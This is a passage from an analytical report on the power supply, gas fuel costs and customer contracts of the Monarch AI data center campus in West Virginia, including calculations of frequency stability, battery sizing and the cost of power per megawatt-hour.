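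Linking the nodes would also help, because nodes with more working engines could make up for nodes with fewer. For all 864 engines on one network, the same calculation gives about 2,004 MW of dependable power, compared with 1,885 MW for 12 separate nodes. But a shared network can also spread a fault, so designers often use links that they can open quickly. Ross describes each node as powering one wing and doesn't mention links between them.

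### Why does AI training make power swing?

A company trains a large AI model by dividing the work among thousands of chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), a study by Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, explains why the power use of these chips rises and falls together. In each training step, every GPU first computes on its own share of the data, which takes a lot of power. Then all the GPUs exchange results, which takes much less. No GPU can start the next step until the exchange is finished, so thousands of them switch between high and low power at the same time.

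In an ordinary data center, servers are usually busy at different times, so total power demand stays fairly smooth. In synchronized training, their demand rises and falls together with each step. A step typically lasts from a fraction of a second to several seconds, and the whole building's power demand can swing at that rate for weeks.

Meta reported in 2024 that its data center's power demand could jump by tens of megawatts in an instant when it trained its Llama 3 models on up to 16,000 GPUs. *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) describes training loads that go from full power to nearly idle in fractions of a second. Choukse and colleagues found that the swings grow with the size of the training job, and Monarch's first phase could hold many times as many chips as Meta used.

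Some of the largest changes in power demand happen only occasionally. Demand rises quickly when a job starts and falls quickly when it ends or crashes. It may also fall when the chips pause while the system saves a copy of the model, so that a crash won't destroy weeks of work.

Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) confirms that running a finished model, called inference, does not create the repeated power swings that training does. Users send requests at different times, and the chips process them more or less independently. Monarch's power demand will therefore be easier to meet if its customers mostly run inference than if they train one very large model across the whole campus.

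### What happens to the frequency in an islanded system?

When demand suddenly exceeds supply, the extra energy first comes from the rotating engines and generators. They slow down, and the frequency falls. When demand drops, the engines have more fuel than they need, so they speed up and the frequency rises. For the first moment, before any control system reacts, the rate of change is approximately

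rate of change of frequency = f × ΔP / (2 × H × S).

Here f is the normal frequency, ΔP is the imbalance in megawatts, and S is the combined capacity of the running generators. H is the inertia constant, the number of seconds the energy in the rotating parts could supply full output. For fast gas engines, H is often around one second.

If 800 engines with a combined capacity of 2,000 MW are running and demand rises by 300 MW, the frequency starts to fall at 60 × 300 / (2 × 1 × 2,000) = 4.5 Hz per second. If nothing responded, it would reach 57 Hz in about two thirds of a second. At around that frequency, protective equipment often disconnects generators to prevent damage, which makes the shortage worse and can black out the site.

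The same 300 MW step would change the frequency of the public grid by only about 0.01 Hz, because PJM is part of the Eastern Interconnection, a network of generators across most of eastern North America.

A separate node would be more vulnerable than the whole campus. Suppose one wing has 68 engines running when a training job crashes, cutting the wing's demand by 100 MW. By the formula, frequency would initially rise at almost 18 Hz per second. No gas engine can reduce its output fast enough to prevent a dangerous rise in speed, so something else has to absorb the excess power almost immediately.

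### What the batteries do

A battery has no heavy parts to accelerate. Its inverter, which converts direct current into alternating current, can change the output within a few hundredths of a second. The battery supplies the extra power when demand rises, while the engines increase their output. When demand falls, it charges with the surplus while the engines reduce their fuel supply.

An islanded site with large load swings would normally use at least some grid-forming inverters. These create their own steady voltage and frequency, so the battery supplies missing power without waiting for a measurement. A grid-following inverter instead measures the frequency of an existing network and adjusts to it.

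How large does the battery have to be? Suppose demand rises by 300 MW and the engines increase their output evenly over seven seconds. At first the battery has to supply all 300 MW. Halfway through it supplies 150 MW, and after seven seconds it supplies nothing. The energy it delivers is the area of a triangle:

½ × 300 MW × 7 seconds = 1,050 megawatt-seconds ≈ 0.3 MWh.

This is very little energy for so much power. A typical grid battery can run at full output for two to four hours, so one with 300 MW of power would store at least 600 MWh, about 2,000 times as much as the step requires. Even if the engines took 4.5 minutes instead of the claimed seven seconds, the battery would have to supply only about 11 MWh, less than 2% of the 600 MWh.

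Monarch's battery therefore needs high power more than large storage. Its designers could choose fast-discharging cells or supercapacitors, which store less energy than batteries but charge and discharge faster. A larger battery would still be useful if a whole group of engines failed. At a total load of 1,725 MW, 600 MWh would last about 20 minutes, long enough to start spare engines or to save customers' work and shut down in an orderly way. But to carry that load, the inverters would need to supply 1,725 MW rather than 300 MW.

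The capacity of Monarch's batteries is still unspecified, according to Cleanview's *Monarch Compute Campus*. For a rough comparison, Caterpillar and the developer Joule Capital Partners announced a 4 GW power system for a Utah data center campus in 2025, with G3520K generator sets and 1.1 GWh of grid-forming batteries. At the same ratio of battery storage to power capacity, Monarch's first phase would have about 600 MWh.

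Repeated swings in demand wear a battery more than a single step does. If demand alternated every second between 150 MW above its average and 150 MW below it, the engines could run steadily at the average while the battery covered the difference. Each discharge would take only 0.04 MWh, but over a day the battery would deliver 1,800 MWh in more than 40,000 discharges. For a 300 MWh battery, that equals six full discharges a day, while a battery on the public grid often does one or two. Shallow discharges cause less wear than deep ones, but a battery that did this all year would probably age quickly, and it would lose some energy each time it charged.

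The operator also has to keep the battery partly charged so that it can absorb surplus power when a job crashes and supply extra power when a job starts.

### Smoothing the load at the chips

Reducing swings in power demand inside the computers is often cheaper than correcting them at the power plant. NVIDIA built three controls for this into its GB200 systems. The first limits how fast a chip's power can rise, the second sets a minimum power level while a job is running, and the third delays the fall in power when the job stops.

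NVIDIA added a small energy store to the newer GB300. According to NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*, the system caps power as a job starts, uses the store to fill short gaps, and can keep the GPUs busy with useless work ("GPU burn") so that their power use falls gradually.

Keeping chips busy when they have no useful work to do uses extra energy. If a chip spends equal time at full power and half power, it averages 75% of full power. Raising the minimum to 80% cuts the swing by more than half but raises the average to 90%, so the chip uses 20% more energy for the same useful work. On a site that burns its own gas, this increases the fuel bill and emissions.

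The cloud company Oracle uses software instead. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a program that adds work when power use is low and holds back when it is high. Oracle could install it on machines it already had. Oracle also argues that the smoothing equipment in some NVIDIA racks lasts only one to two years, depending on use, and is not a practical long-term answer. Oracle has its own method to promote, but if its estimate is right, a site that expects to run for decades shouldn't rely only on the equipment in the racks.

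Other researchers are working on the power supply itself. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) proposes an electronic filter, and *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) proposes a hybrid storage system. Hybrid systems generally use one device for the fastest changes in power and another for slower ones, so the battery doesn't have to handle both.

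A good design for Monarch would probably combine these methods. The chips would remove the sharpest swings, the batteries would cover most of what remained, and the engines would follow average demand over several seconds or minutes. The power plant's owner and the customers would have to cooperate, because the customers control the software. A customer who turned off the smoothing to train slightly faster could disturb the supply for the whole wing.

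### Would turbines be better?

Turbines have more inertia than gas engines. Large turbine generators have heavy rotors, commonly with an inertia constant of about four seconds. With 2 GW of such machines running, a 300 MW step would initially change the frequency by 1.1 Hz per second instead of 4.5. Turbines also have fewer moving parts, so a plant needs fewer mechanics.

Engines lose less efficiency than gas turbines at part load. A simple gas turbine often burns a quarter more fuel per kilowatt-hour at half output than at full output, compared with 6% more for the G3520H. An engine plant's operator can also switch off a few engines and run the others close to their best efficiency. Engines also need less gas pressure. The G3516 Fast Response accepts gas at 1.5 to 5 pounds per square inch, while turbines often need several hundred and may require a compressor, which adds another machine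 that can fail.

Repeated swings in load can damage both turbines and engines. NVIDIA warns that the swings could cause resonance, where they match a machine's natural frequency and make small vibrations grow. The long shafts of large turbines are a particular concern because they can twist slightly back and forth until the metal cracks. Engine shafts twist too, and Caterpillar offers a vibration analysis for the G3516. An engineer would want to repeat that analysis using the frequencies at which power demand swings during AI training.

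Even a seven-second start is too slow for a load that changes several times a second, so any of these engines would need batteries or a steadier computing load, however quickly it starts. Generators can take from one minute to 90 minutes to respond to a rise in demand, according to NVIDIA. The fast-response engines are far quicker than that, and continuous-duty engines are near the fast end of the range.

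If batteries handle the fast changes in load, the main reasons to choose engines are their efficiency, the small size of each unit and their early delivery. These advantages seem to justify AIP's choice of engines over small turbines. But engines need a lot of maintenance, and their exhaust is harder to clean.

### Has anyone done this before?

Mines, oil fields and remote towns have run on engines without a grid connection for decades, so the basic method is well proven. These systems are usually far smaller than Monarch, and their loads don't rise and fall in unison every second.

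Large engine plants also exist, but they are normally connected to a grid. IPP3 in Jordan, for years the world's largest, has 38 engines with a total capacity of 573 MW and supplies the national grid. Monarch's first phase would have almost four times the capacity and 23 times as many engines.

xAI's sites near Memphis, the closest examples among AI data centers, show that a developer can run large training clusters on gas generators and batteries. But xAI has relied mainly on turbines, and its first Memphis site also has a grid connection, so the sites don't test the combination planned at Monarch.

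Caterpillar (2025) introduced a 3.1 MW version of its fast-response generator set for standby power and demand response, in which a customer runs its generators for short periods when the grid is short of power. Experience from that work shows how well the sets start, but not how well they last when running 8,760 hours a year under varying load.

Other companies also plan to power data centers with gas engines. VoltaGrid, a supplier of onsite power, has applied to install J620 gas engines at Quincy, Washington, according to the Washington Department of Ecology's *Revised Notice of Construction Permit Application*. But the application isn't evidence of how reliably the engines will run. No AI campus running hundreds of gas engines without the grid has a public operating record yet, so Nscale will have to find out during commissioning whether Monarch's engines fail independently and whether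 its batteries can hold the frequency steady. The safest test would be to load one 180 MW node in stages, with deliberate engine failures and sudden load changes, before customers depend on it.

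## Where will the gas come from, and what will the power cost?

At full output, the 864 engines in Monarch's first phase would burn about 0.42 billion cubic feet of natural gas a day. The gas is to come through a new pipeline that Hope Gas, a West Virginia utility, planned to finish by the end of 2026. If gas costs $3 per million Btu, the electricity would cost roughly $65 per megawatt-hour (MWh), somewhat less than the state's industrial customers pay for grid power.

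### How much gas will the engines burn?

The fuel need is the plant's output multiplied by its heat rate. By Caterpillar's figures, the G3520H, which fits the permit application well, needs about 8,400 Btu of purchased gas per kilowatt-hour. With every engine at full output, the plant would need

2,160,000 kW × 8,400 Btu/kWh ≈ 18,100 million Btu an hour.

A cubic foot of pipeline gas holds about 1,037 Btu, so this is 17.5 million cubic feet an hour, or 0.42 billion a day.

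The plant should normally burn less because some engines will be spares. The estimated load, including cooling and losses, is 1,725 MW.

| Case | Output | Heat rate | Gas per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 864 engines, as efficient as the G3520H | 2,160 MW | 8,400 Btu/kWh | 0.42 billion cubic feet |
| Estimated load, same engines | 1,725 MW | 8,400 Btu/kWh | 0.34 billion |
| Estimated load, engines like the older G3516 | 1,725 MW | 10,600 Btu/kWh | 0.42 billion |
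| Planned 8 GW campus at full output | 8,000 MW | 8,400 Btu/kWh | 1.56 billion |

A modern 16-cylinder engine would give almost the same result as the G3520H. Caterpillar's *G3516H 2027kW* lists a maximum efficiency of 45.3% for one such engine, compared with 45.0% for the G3520H.

West Virginia has produced roughly 9 billion cubic feet of gas a day in recent years, mostly from the Marcellus and Utica shale fields. At the estimated load, the first phase would use about 4% of that output, and the full 8 GW would use about a sixth. The state uses only around 0.6 billion cubic feet a day, including the gas that runs wells and pipelines, and sends most of the rest elsewhere. The first phase would therefore raise the state's gas use by more than half.

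### The Hope Gas pipeline

Getting the gas to Point Pleasant is harder than finding it. Hope Gas will invest in and operate a $250 million pipeline project in Mason County, according to Douglas's *Hope Gas Announces $250M Pipeline Expansion*. The first phase is a 30-mile, 24-inch-diameter line. Governor Patrick Morrisey announced it on March 4, with construction to begin in April and finish by the end of 2026, according to ENR's *New $250M W.Va. Gas Pipeline Set to Begin Construction*. Cleanview calls it the Prosperity Line.

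A 24-inch line could supply the whole first phase with some capacity left over. By the Weymouth equation, a standard formula for gas flow in pipes, a 30-mile line of that size can carry about 0.6 billion cubic feet a day if the gas enters at 1,000 pounds per square inch and leaves at 600. I assumed those pressures, which are ordinary for a large gas line.

Monarch will have to share that capacity. Douglas lists other possible users, including planned projects by Babcock & Wilcox, the metal producer Felman Alloys and Hope's own distribution network. An 8 GW campus would need about two and a half times as much gas as one 24-inch line can carry, so the later phases will need more pipelines or a lot more compression.

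In March, Hope announced the line's length and diameter but not its exact route or the larger pipeline that will feed it. One candidate is Columbia Gas Transmission's Mountaineer XPress. When the West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection (WVDEP) approved a stormwater permit for that pipeline in 2018, Columbia planned about 171 miles of pipe through 14 counties, including Mason. Mountaineer XPress can carry about 2.7 billion cubic feet a day, more than six times what the first phase needs at full output. But other companies have already reserved much of the capacity on pipelines like this, and being near one helps a buyer little without the right to ship gas through it.

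At least part of the work probably did not start in April as planned. The state was still reviewing a construction permit for the pipelines to the campus in mid-June, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *WV DEP Reviews Gas Pipe Permits for Data Center in Mason County* (2026).

### Who will sell the gas?

Monarch's owner needs to buy gas from either a producer or a trader, at a fixed price or one that follows the market. It also needs to buy the right to move the gas through Hope's line and whichever larger pipeline feeds that line.

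Pipelines sell two main kinds of service, firm and interruptible. Firm customers pay for reserved space every day, whether they use it or not. Interruptible customers pay less, but the pipeline can cut them off when firm customers need the space, usually on the coldest days. A power plant on the public grid can sometimes manage with interruptible service because other plants can replace its output. An islanded data center has no other supply, so it needs firm service all the way from the gas field.

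Neither AIP nor Nscale has announced a gas supplier, a price or a firm transport contract. Nscale may still have a contract, because large buyers often keep them private and Hope would be unlikely to spend $250 million without some commitment from its largest customer. But without a public contract, the cost of Monarch's power is hard to predict, because fuel is one of the two largest parts of it.

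### What happens if the gas stops?

If the gas supply failed at the far end of the line, the engines could run for about an hour at the estimated load on the gas already in the pipe. Thirty miles of 24-inch pipe at an average pressure of 800 pounds per square inch holds about 29 million cubic feet, and the engines could use roughly half of that before the pressure dropped too far. If the pipe broke near the campus, the engines might run for only minutes.

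After that, only the batteries and the emergency diesel engines would be left, and the computers would have to shut down.

Gas supply failures are uncommon but tend to happen when demand is high. In December 2022, wells and equipment froze across the Marcellus and Utica fields, and gas production fell sharply just as homes and power plants needed more. A plant with firm transport could still have run short if its supplier had no gas to deliver.

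Monarch's main engines probably can't switch to another fuel. Caterpillar's *G3520 2500 kW* lists only natural gas, with up to 5% hydrogen, as fuel for the fast-response model. The G3516H accepts up to 25% hydrogen, but even that blend would replace less than a tenth of the natural gas, because a cubic foot of hydrogen holds about a third as much energy. The engines would therefore still need pipeline gas if Fidelis's hydrogen plan were revived.

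Another developer has planned for a second fuel. WVDEP's draft *Permit R13-3713*, for Fundamental Data's Ridgeline power plant elsewhere in West Virginia, lists turbines that can burn gas or diesel. They could take in about 80% as much fuel energy on diesel as on gas, so Ridgeline could run through a long gas outage if it had enough diesel stored.

Nscale could get similar protection by storing liquefied natural gas, which takes up about 1/600 the space of ordinary gas. One day's supply for a 1,725 MW load would be about 4.2 million gallons. Nscale has not announced any such storage. It would be expensive, but probably not out of proportion to the cost of the campus, where the chips cost far more than the power plant.

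A second pipeline would be the more usual solution. Cleanview says the site has access to several laterals, the smaller lines that branch off a main pipeline. If two laterals came from separate main lines, either could keep part of the campus running when the other failed, but two from the same main line would protect only against a local break. Nscale hasn't said how many it will connect to.

### Could trucks replace a late pipeline?

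The completion date for the gas pipeline to Project Jupiter, Oracle's New Mexico campus, slipped from August 15, 2026 to February 1, 2027, after state regulators had refused the pipeline twice, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026). Citing Bloomberg, Nexithon reports that Oracle may truck in gas at about four times the cost of pipeline gas. Oracle has already run a data center near Salt Lake City on trucked gas for more than a year.

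Trucks could supply enough gas for part of Monarch's first phase, but not all of it. A tanker carries about 10,000 gallons of liquefied gas, so the estimated first-phase load would take about 420 deliveries a day, or one every three and a half minutes. A single power node with a load of 144 MW would need about 35 a day, which is feasible for a few months. If Hope finished late, Nscale could use trucked gas to test the first engines and supply the first customers.

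### What will each megawatt-hour cost?

Nscale has not published a power price, so the estimate below combines Caterpillar's heat rate with typical industry costs. It assumes an average load of 1,725 MW, or 15.1 million MWh a year. It uses a slightly higher heat rate than Caterpillar's, 8,500 Btu per kWh, because the engines will often run below full output.

The largest assumption is the price of the power plant. At $1,500 per kilowatt, the middle of the usual range for gas-engine plants, 2,160 MW would cost $3.24 billion. To turn this into a yearly cost, suppose that investors need a 10% return and get their money back over 20 years. The yearly payment is

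cost × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n) = $3.24 billion × 0.1175 ≈ $381 million,

where r is the return and n the number of years. Divided by 15.1 million MWh, this is about $25 per MWh.

| Part of the cost | Assumption | Cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | 8.5 million Btu per MWh, at $3 per million Btu delivered | $25.50 |
| Engines, installation and electrical equipment | $1,500 per kilowatt, 10% return over 20 years | $25 |
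| Maintenance | Typical for gas engines of this size, including rebuilds | $12 |
| Batteries | 600 MWh at $300 per kWh, replaced after 10 years | $2 |
| Total | | About $65 |

The plant could plausibly cost between $1,000 and $2,000 per kilowatt, and maintenance between $10 and $20 per MWh. These ranges would put the total cost of power between about $55 and $80 per MWh. If the computers' average load were 1,400 MW instead of 1,725 MW, the owner would have to recover the same investment from fewer megawatt-hours, which would add about $6 per MWh.

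The fuel price includes delivery. If Monarch paid for Hope's entire $250 million pipeline project on the same 10% and 20-year terms, it would add about $0.23 per million Btu to the gas price, or $2 per MWh.

### How does the cost change with the gas price?

Each extra dollar per million Btu adds $8.50 to the cost of a megawatt-hour and about $128 million to Monarch's yearly fuel bill.

| Delivered gas price per million Btu | Power cost per MWh | Fuel bill per year |
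|---|---|---|
| $2 | $56 | $257 million |
| $3 | $65 | $385 million |
| $4 | $73 | $514 million |
| $6 | $90 | $770 million |
| $12, four times the $3 price | $141 | $1.54 billion |

Gas prices have moved across much of this range since 2022. At Henry Hub, the Louisiana trading point that sets the US benchmark, gas averaged about $6.45 in 2022, $2.20 in 2024 and $3.50 in 2025. Appalachian gas usually costs less than the benchmark because the region produces more than its pipelines can easily carry. That makes $3 a reasonable middle case for delivered gas, but an owner planning for 20 years should expect some years at $6.

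The choice of engine affects the cost of power about as much as a moderate change in the gas price. At $3 gas, engines as inefficient as the older G3516 would add $6 to $7 per MWh, or about $100 million a year.

### Is this cheaper than grid power?

West Virginia's industrial customers have recently paid very roughly $80 per MWh on average. If Monarch paid that much for grid power, its own power would be cheaper as long as delivered gas stayed below about $4.80. But a utility would probably charge less per MWh to a huge customer with a steady load. On cost alone, grid and onsite power look fairly close.

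The cost of power won't decide whether Monarch makes money. Thomas's revenue estimate implies roughly $14 billion to $17 billion a year for 1.38 GW of computing. At $65 per MWh, power would cost a little under $1 billion a year, about 6% to 7% of that revenue. If the gas price doubled to $6, the fuel bill would rise by $385 million a year, less than two weeks of revenue. This also explains why Oracle would consider gas at four times the normal price.

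### Will the project raise other customers' rates?

In January, AIP and Caterpillar described the self-supplied campus as "designed to not increase rates or add costs for existing utility customers". Nscale (2026) also said in March that independence from the local grid would protect ratepayers' bills.

The promise is convincing for the direct costs of electricity. A large data center on the grid can raise other customers' bills because the utility has to build lines and substations for it, and regulators may spread part of that cost across all customers. If the data center closes early or never reaches its planned size, the other customers may keep paying for equipment that nobody needs. Monarch avoids both problems as long as it stays disconnected from the grid.

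Generating power onsite also avoids adding to the shortage of generating capacity in PJM. PJM pays power plants to be available when demand is highest, and customers cover the cost through their bills. The price in PJM's auctions rose from about $29 per MW per day for 2024–25 to about $329 for 2026–27, partly because forecasts of data center demand grew faster than supply. At the later price, 1,725 MW of capacity costs about $207 million a year. If Monarch relied on the grid, it could pay that bill, but its demand would also raise the price for everyone else, or use up reserves if the price had already reached PJM's limit. Starwood's Tamarack campus in the same county will add to demand on the grid, from which it is to take 2.16 GW, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *$12B Data Center Coming to Mason County, WV* (2026).

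A large grid customer can also lower everyone else's rates if it pays its full share of the cost of existing power plants and lines. An islanded campus removes that possible benefit along with the risk. AIP and Caterpillar said Monarch would support grid reliability, but an islanded campus does so only by not drawing power from the grid.

#### The price of gas

Monarch is most likely to affect other people's bills through its demand for gas. Appalachia produces roughly 36 billion cubic feet a day, so the first phase would use about 1% of the region's output. As an illustration, if each 1% of extra demand raised the regional price by 2%, gas at $3 per million Btu would rise by about 6 cents. A home that burns 80 million Btu a year would pay about $5 more. The effect on electricity bills in West Virginia would be even smaller, because most of the state's power plants burn coal.

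Many such projects together could have a much larger effect. If the 90 GW of onsite power that Thomas counted all ran nonstop on gas at Monarch's heat rate, it would burn almost 18 billion cubic feet a day, about a sixth of current US production. Developers will probably build only part of it, and some of it won't burn gas. Still, the campuses could together raise the gas price even if each one keeps its promise that its own effect will be small.

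Power Magazine reported in August 2026 that a state air or construction permit typically covers only one phase of a multi-gigawatt campus and leaves out its electricity supply and the cumulative effects of the full project. State electricity officials increasingly see these gaps as a problem.

Higher gas prices also benefit some West Virginians, including the owners of gas rights. GO-WV, the gas industry's state trade group, welcomed Monarch because it would use West Virginia's gas within the state.

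#### The cost of the pipeline

AIP and Nscale's promise concerns electricity customers, but Hope's gas customers could be affected too. The State of West Virginia's *Hope Gas Announces $250 Million Pipeline Investment to Strengthen Energy Infrastructure* describes the project as entirely privately funded, which means taxpayers aren't paying for it. Gas customers still might, because a regulated gas utility normally recovers its private investment, with a profit, through their rates.

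If Monarch signs a long contract that covers the cost of the line, Hope's other customers should pay little and may get better service. If Monarch is late, uses less gas than planned or fails, Hope might ask regulators to let it recover more of that cost from those customers. On the terms used above, recovering the full $250 million would take about $29 million a year. Regulators could refuse, and a contract with a minimum payment would largely prevent the problem. The main open question about Monarch's effect on local bills is whether Hope has such a contract.

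#### Competition for equipment

Monarch's order takes up factory capacity that other buyers could have used. The effect on electricity rates is probably small, because utilities in the region mostly want large turbines and Monarch is buying small engines. Hospitals and factories that need backup generators are more likely to face longer waits or higher prices. Monarch will also need transformers and switchgear, which utilities buy in large numbers, but nobody has measured how much this project adds to the price of that equipment.

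#### A later connection to the grid

Nscale's promise depends on the campus staying off the grid, but the campus's microgrid design would allow a later grid connection for exporting power. Cleanview has found no public plans for such a connection.

Exports could help other customers by adding supply on very hot or cold days, when the grid needs it most. Once Nscale has paid for the engines, each extra megawatt-hour costs about $38 in fuel and maintenance, so it could profit from exports whenever PJM's price was higher. But Nscale bought its spare engines to protect its own customers, and it would have little dependable power to sell unless the computers used less.

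A connection that can export power can usually also import it. If Nscale relied on the grid as a backup, PJM might have to keep lines and power plants ready for a sudden demand of up to 1,725 MW, possibly on a day when frozen gas wells had also shut down other power plants. Other customers could share the cost of that reserve unless Nscale paid for all of it. Regulators could prevent this by approving an export-only connection or by charging Nscale for the full amount of backup power it is allowed to draw.

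## Who bought the project, and who will use its power?

Nscale, a London company that builds data centers and rents out the AI chips in them, agreed in March 2026 to buy AIP, about seven weeks after AIP ordered the engines. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, is the only customer known to have signed a contract for the campus. The contract is for 460 MW, a third of the first phase. Microsoft, the first customer Nscale announced, reportedly dropped out over the summer.

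### What did Nscale buy?

Nscale took on the entire staff of AIP and Fidelis along with the campus (Nscale, 2026). They were to form a new Houston division, Nscale Energy & Power, led by AIP's chief executive, Daniel Shapiro, so the people who ordered the engines would still be responsible for running them.

AIP did not yet own all the land. It "holds rights to acquire" the 2,250 acres, according to *Nscale to acquire American Intelligence & Power Corporation* (2026) by Aker, a Norwegian investment company and one of Nscale's main shareholders. Such rights are usually options to buy at an agreed price, so Nscale would still have to pay for the land. Even at $20,000 an acre, the site would cost $45 million, less than 0.1% of the planned spending on the campus.

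Nscale's two March releases give neither a price for AIP nor a closing date. The purchase has almost certainly closed, because Nscale has acted as the owner since. Its subsidiary applied for the air permit in April, and in August it signed a contract to supply computing from the site.

The Caterpillar order still seems to be in place after the sale. Nscale said it would still install 2 GW of Caterpillar's generator sets, though later than AIP had planned. A company's contracts normally stay in force when its shares are sold, so AIP probably remains the buyer under the January agreement, with Nscale as its parent.

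The investor 8090 Industries was on both sides of the deal. It had launched AIP with Fidelis, and it co-led the $2 billion funding round that Nscale announced in early 2026. No price has been published, so outsiders can't tell whether Nscale overpaid.

### Who is Nscale?

Nscale is a neocloud, a cloud company that specializes in renting out AI chips. It was part of Arkon Energy, an Australian bitcoin miner, until 2024. A funding round in early 2026 valued it at $14.6 billion, according to Kobie (2026), in *Reports*. Its directors include Sheryl Sandberg, formerly of Meta, and Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister.

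Nscale's chip supplier, NVIDIA, is also an investor in the company. NVIDIA now holds about $99 billion of shares in companies that buy its chips, according to *Nscale closed a $3.36B pre-IPO round led by Third Point* (Stanciuc, 2026). Such investments help young companies pay for their chips, but make it harder to tell how much demand for them would exist without NVIDIA's money.

Nscale's revenue is growing very quickly from a low base, and its losses are much larger. The figures below come from EconoTimes' *Nscale Estimates Revenue at 14 Times Year-Earlier Level in IPO Filing* (2026). The 2026 figures are the company's estimates, which its auditor has not reviewed.

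| First nine months of the year | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $21 million | $308 million |
| Operating loss | $68 million | $838 million |
| Net loss | $433 million | $1,692 million |

In the first half of 2026, Nscale's direct cost of providing its service was $190 million before depreciation, while its revenue was $141 million (Rijo, 2026, *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*). A data center company hires staff and rents space before its customers start paying, so the shortfall is less alarming than it looks. But Nscale has not yet shown that it can run AI data centers at a profit, and Monarch is far larger than anything it operates.

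### Microsoft's letter of intent

Microsoft signed a letter of intent in March for up to 1.35 GW of computing capacity at Monarch, or about 430,000 of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips. Nscale was to deliver them in stages from late 2027. The two companies planned a multi-year computing contract and a long lease on the buildings.

A letter of intent states that two parties plan to make a contract, but usually doesn't bind them to its main terms. Microsoft had signed a much firmer deal with Nscale six months earlier, for a site in Narvik, Norway. Aker (2025) described that deal as a "binding five-year customer agreement" worth about $6.2 billion. Nscale announced no contract value for the Monarch letter.

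Microsoft withdrew from the letter in the summer, according to Bloomberg reporting summarized in Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale's $45bn AI compute contract*. According to TechFeed, Semafor reported that Microsoft did so after reviewing its data center plans, and that Google had also turned down the same capacity. Both companies are among the world's largest buyers of computing, and both apparently declined because of their own spending reviews. Neither report mentions a fault with the site.

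### Anthropic's contract

On August 26, CNBC reported that Anthropic had agreed to pay Nscale $45 billion over six years for 460 MW at Monarch, starting in late 2027. Nscale would not confirm the details to Kobie. But on August 26, Aker (2026) also told its shareholders that Nscale had signed a contract worth about $45 billion for the Monarch site. Aker did not name the customer.

Three weeks later, Nscale itself named Anthropic in the registration statement for its planned share sale, disclosing a series of agreements worth up to $44.6 billion, Rijo reports. The sums are so close that this must be the Monarch deal. The words "up to" suggest that part of the money depends on options or on how much capacity Nscale delivers.

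On October 19, Reuters reported that Nscale and Anthropic were discussing another deal, worth about $45 billion, according to Slashdot's *Nscale, Anthropic In Talks For New $45 Billion AI Cloud Deal* (2026). Rijo's mid-November account of Nscale's contracts still included only the first deal, though its contract totals date from August 31.

| Customer | Capacity | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Up to 1.35 GW | Letter of intent from March, reportedly abandoned in the summer |
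| Google | Same capacity as offered to Microsoft | Reportedly declined |
| Anthropic | 460 MW | Signed agreements worth up to $44.6 billion |
| Anthropic, second deal | Not announced | Reported talks in October |

### Does Anthropic's share add to Microsoft's?

Anthropic's 460 MW replaces part of Microsoft's 1.35 GW. Nscale expects the first phase to host 1.38 GW, and Microsoft's letter covered nearly all of that, so the first phase could not have held both customers in full. The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (2026) reports that Anthropic will use the first of three buildings, and 460 MW is a third of the first phase's expected capacity.

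Nscale's contract totals are also too small to include the 1.35 GW in the Microsoft letter. On August 31, the company had 1.37 GW of active and contracted capacity across all its sites, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Filing Puts $103.4 Billion in Active and Contracted TCV* (2026). Anthropic accounts for 460 MW of that, which leaves about 910 MW for all other customers. At Anthropic's price, six years of 1.35 GW would cost about $132 billion, more than the $103.4 billion total for all of Nscale's contracts.

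Microsoft remains a large Nscale customer elsewhere. Rijo puts the combined value of Microsoft's and Anthropic's contracts with Nscale at up to $88.4 billion, which leaves as much as $43.8 billion for Microsoft. None of Microsoft's share seems to be for Monarch.

### IT load or total load?

The 460 MW and 1.35 GW figures probably cover only IT load, since Nscale calls the larger one "AI compute capacity". However, developers use such terms loosely.

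The number of chips allows a rough check of whether the 1.35 GW is IT load alone or includes cooling and electrical losses. Dividing 1.35 GW by 430,000 gives 3.1 kW per chip, or about 226 kW for a rack of 72. Industry estimates for a Vera Rubin rack range from very roughly 190 to 230 kW, depending on how hard the owner runs the chips, so the figure fits if it covers only the racks. If it also included cooling and electrical losses equal to 25% of the racks' power, each rack would get 181 kW, a little below the range. An unusually efficient cooling system would close that gap, so the figure is more likely to be IT load alone, but this is not certain.

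### Do the commitments fit the power plant?

With 95% engine availability, the first phase's 2,160 MW of engines can reliably supply about 1,885 MW. The table adds 25% to the computing load for cooling and losses and assumes that a second Anthropic deal would be the same size as the first.

| Customers | IT load | Total load | Share of dependable power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's signed contract | 460 MW | 575 MW | 31% |
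| Anthropic with a second deal | 920 MW | 1,150 MW | 61% |
| All three buildings full | 1,380 MW | 1,725 MW | 92% |
| Microsoft's full 1.35 GW plus Anthropic | 1,810 MW | 2,263 MW | 120% |

The four nodes for Anthropic's building can reliably supply about 628 MW, 53 MW more than the building's estimated load. If the 460 MW figure already includes cooling and losses, the margin is 168 MW.

The larger problem is that about 1,310 MW of dependable power has no known customer. Anthropic's building needs only 288 of the 864 engines. Nscale has more than a year to find a customer before the first chips start up, and demand for computing is strong. Nscale could also delay the other two buildings, though the cost would depend on the undisclosed cancellation terms of the Caterpillar order.

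A second Anthropic deal, if it were for Monarch, would fill another building but also leave the campus dependent on one company. If Anthropic left, the engines and buildings would still be useful, but Nscale would have to rent out several-year-old chips to someone else, probably for much less.

### What is early power worth?

Anthropic's contract puts a price on computing at Monarch:

$45 billion / (6 years × 460 MW) ≈ $16.3 million per MW a year.

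If the computers run constantly, each megawatt of capacity amounts to 8,760 MWh a year, so Anthropic pays about $1,860 per MWh. Most of this pays for the chips. The rest covers buildings, network, staff, electricity and Nscale's profit.

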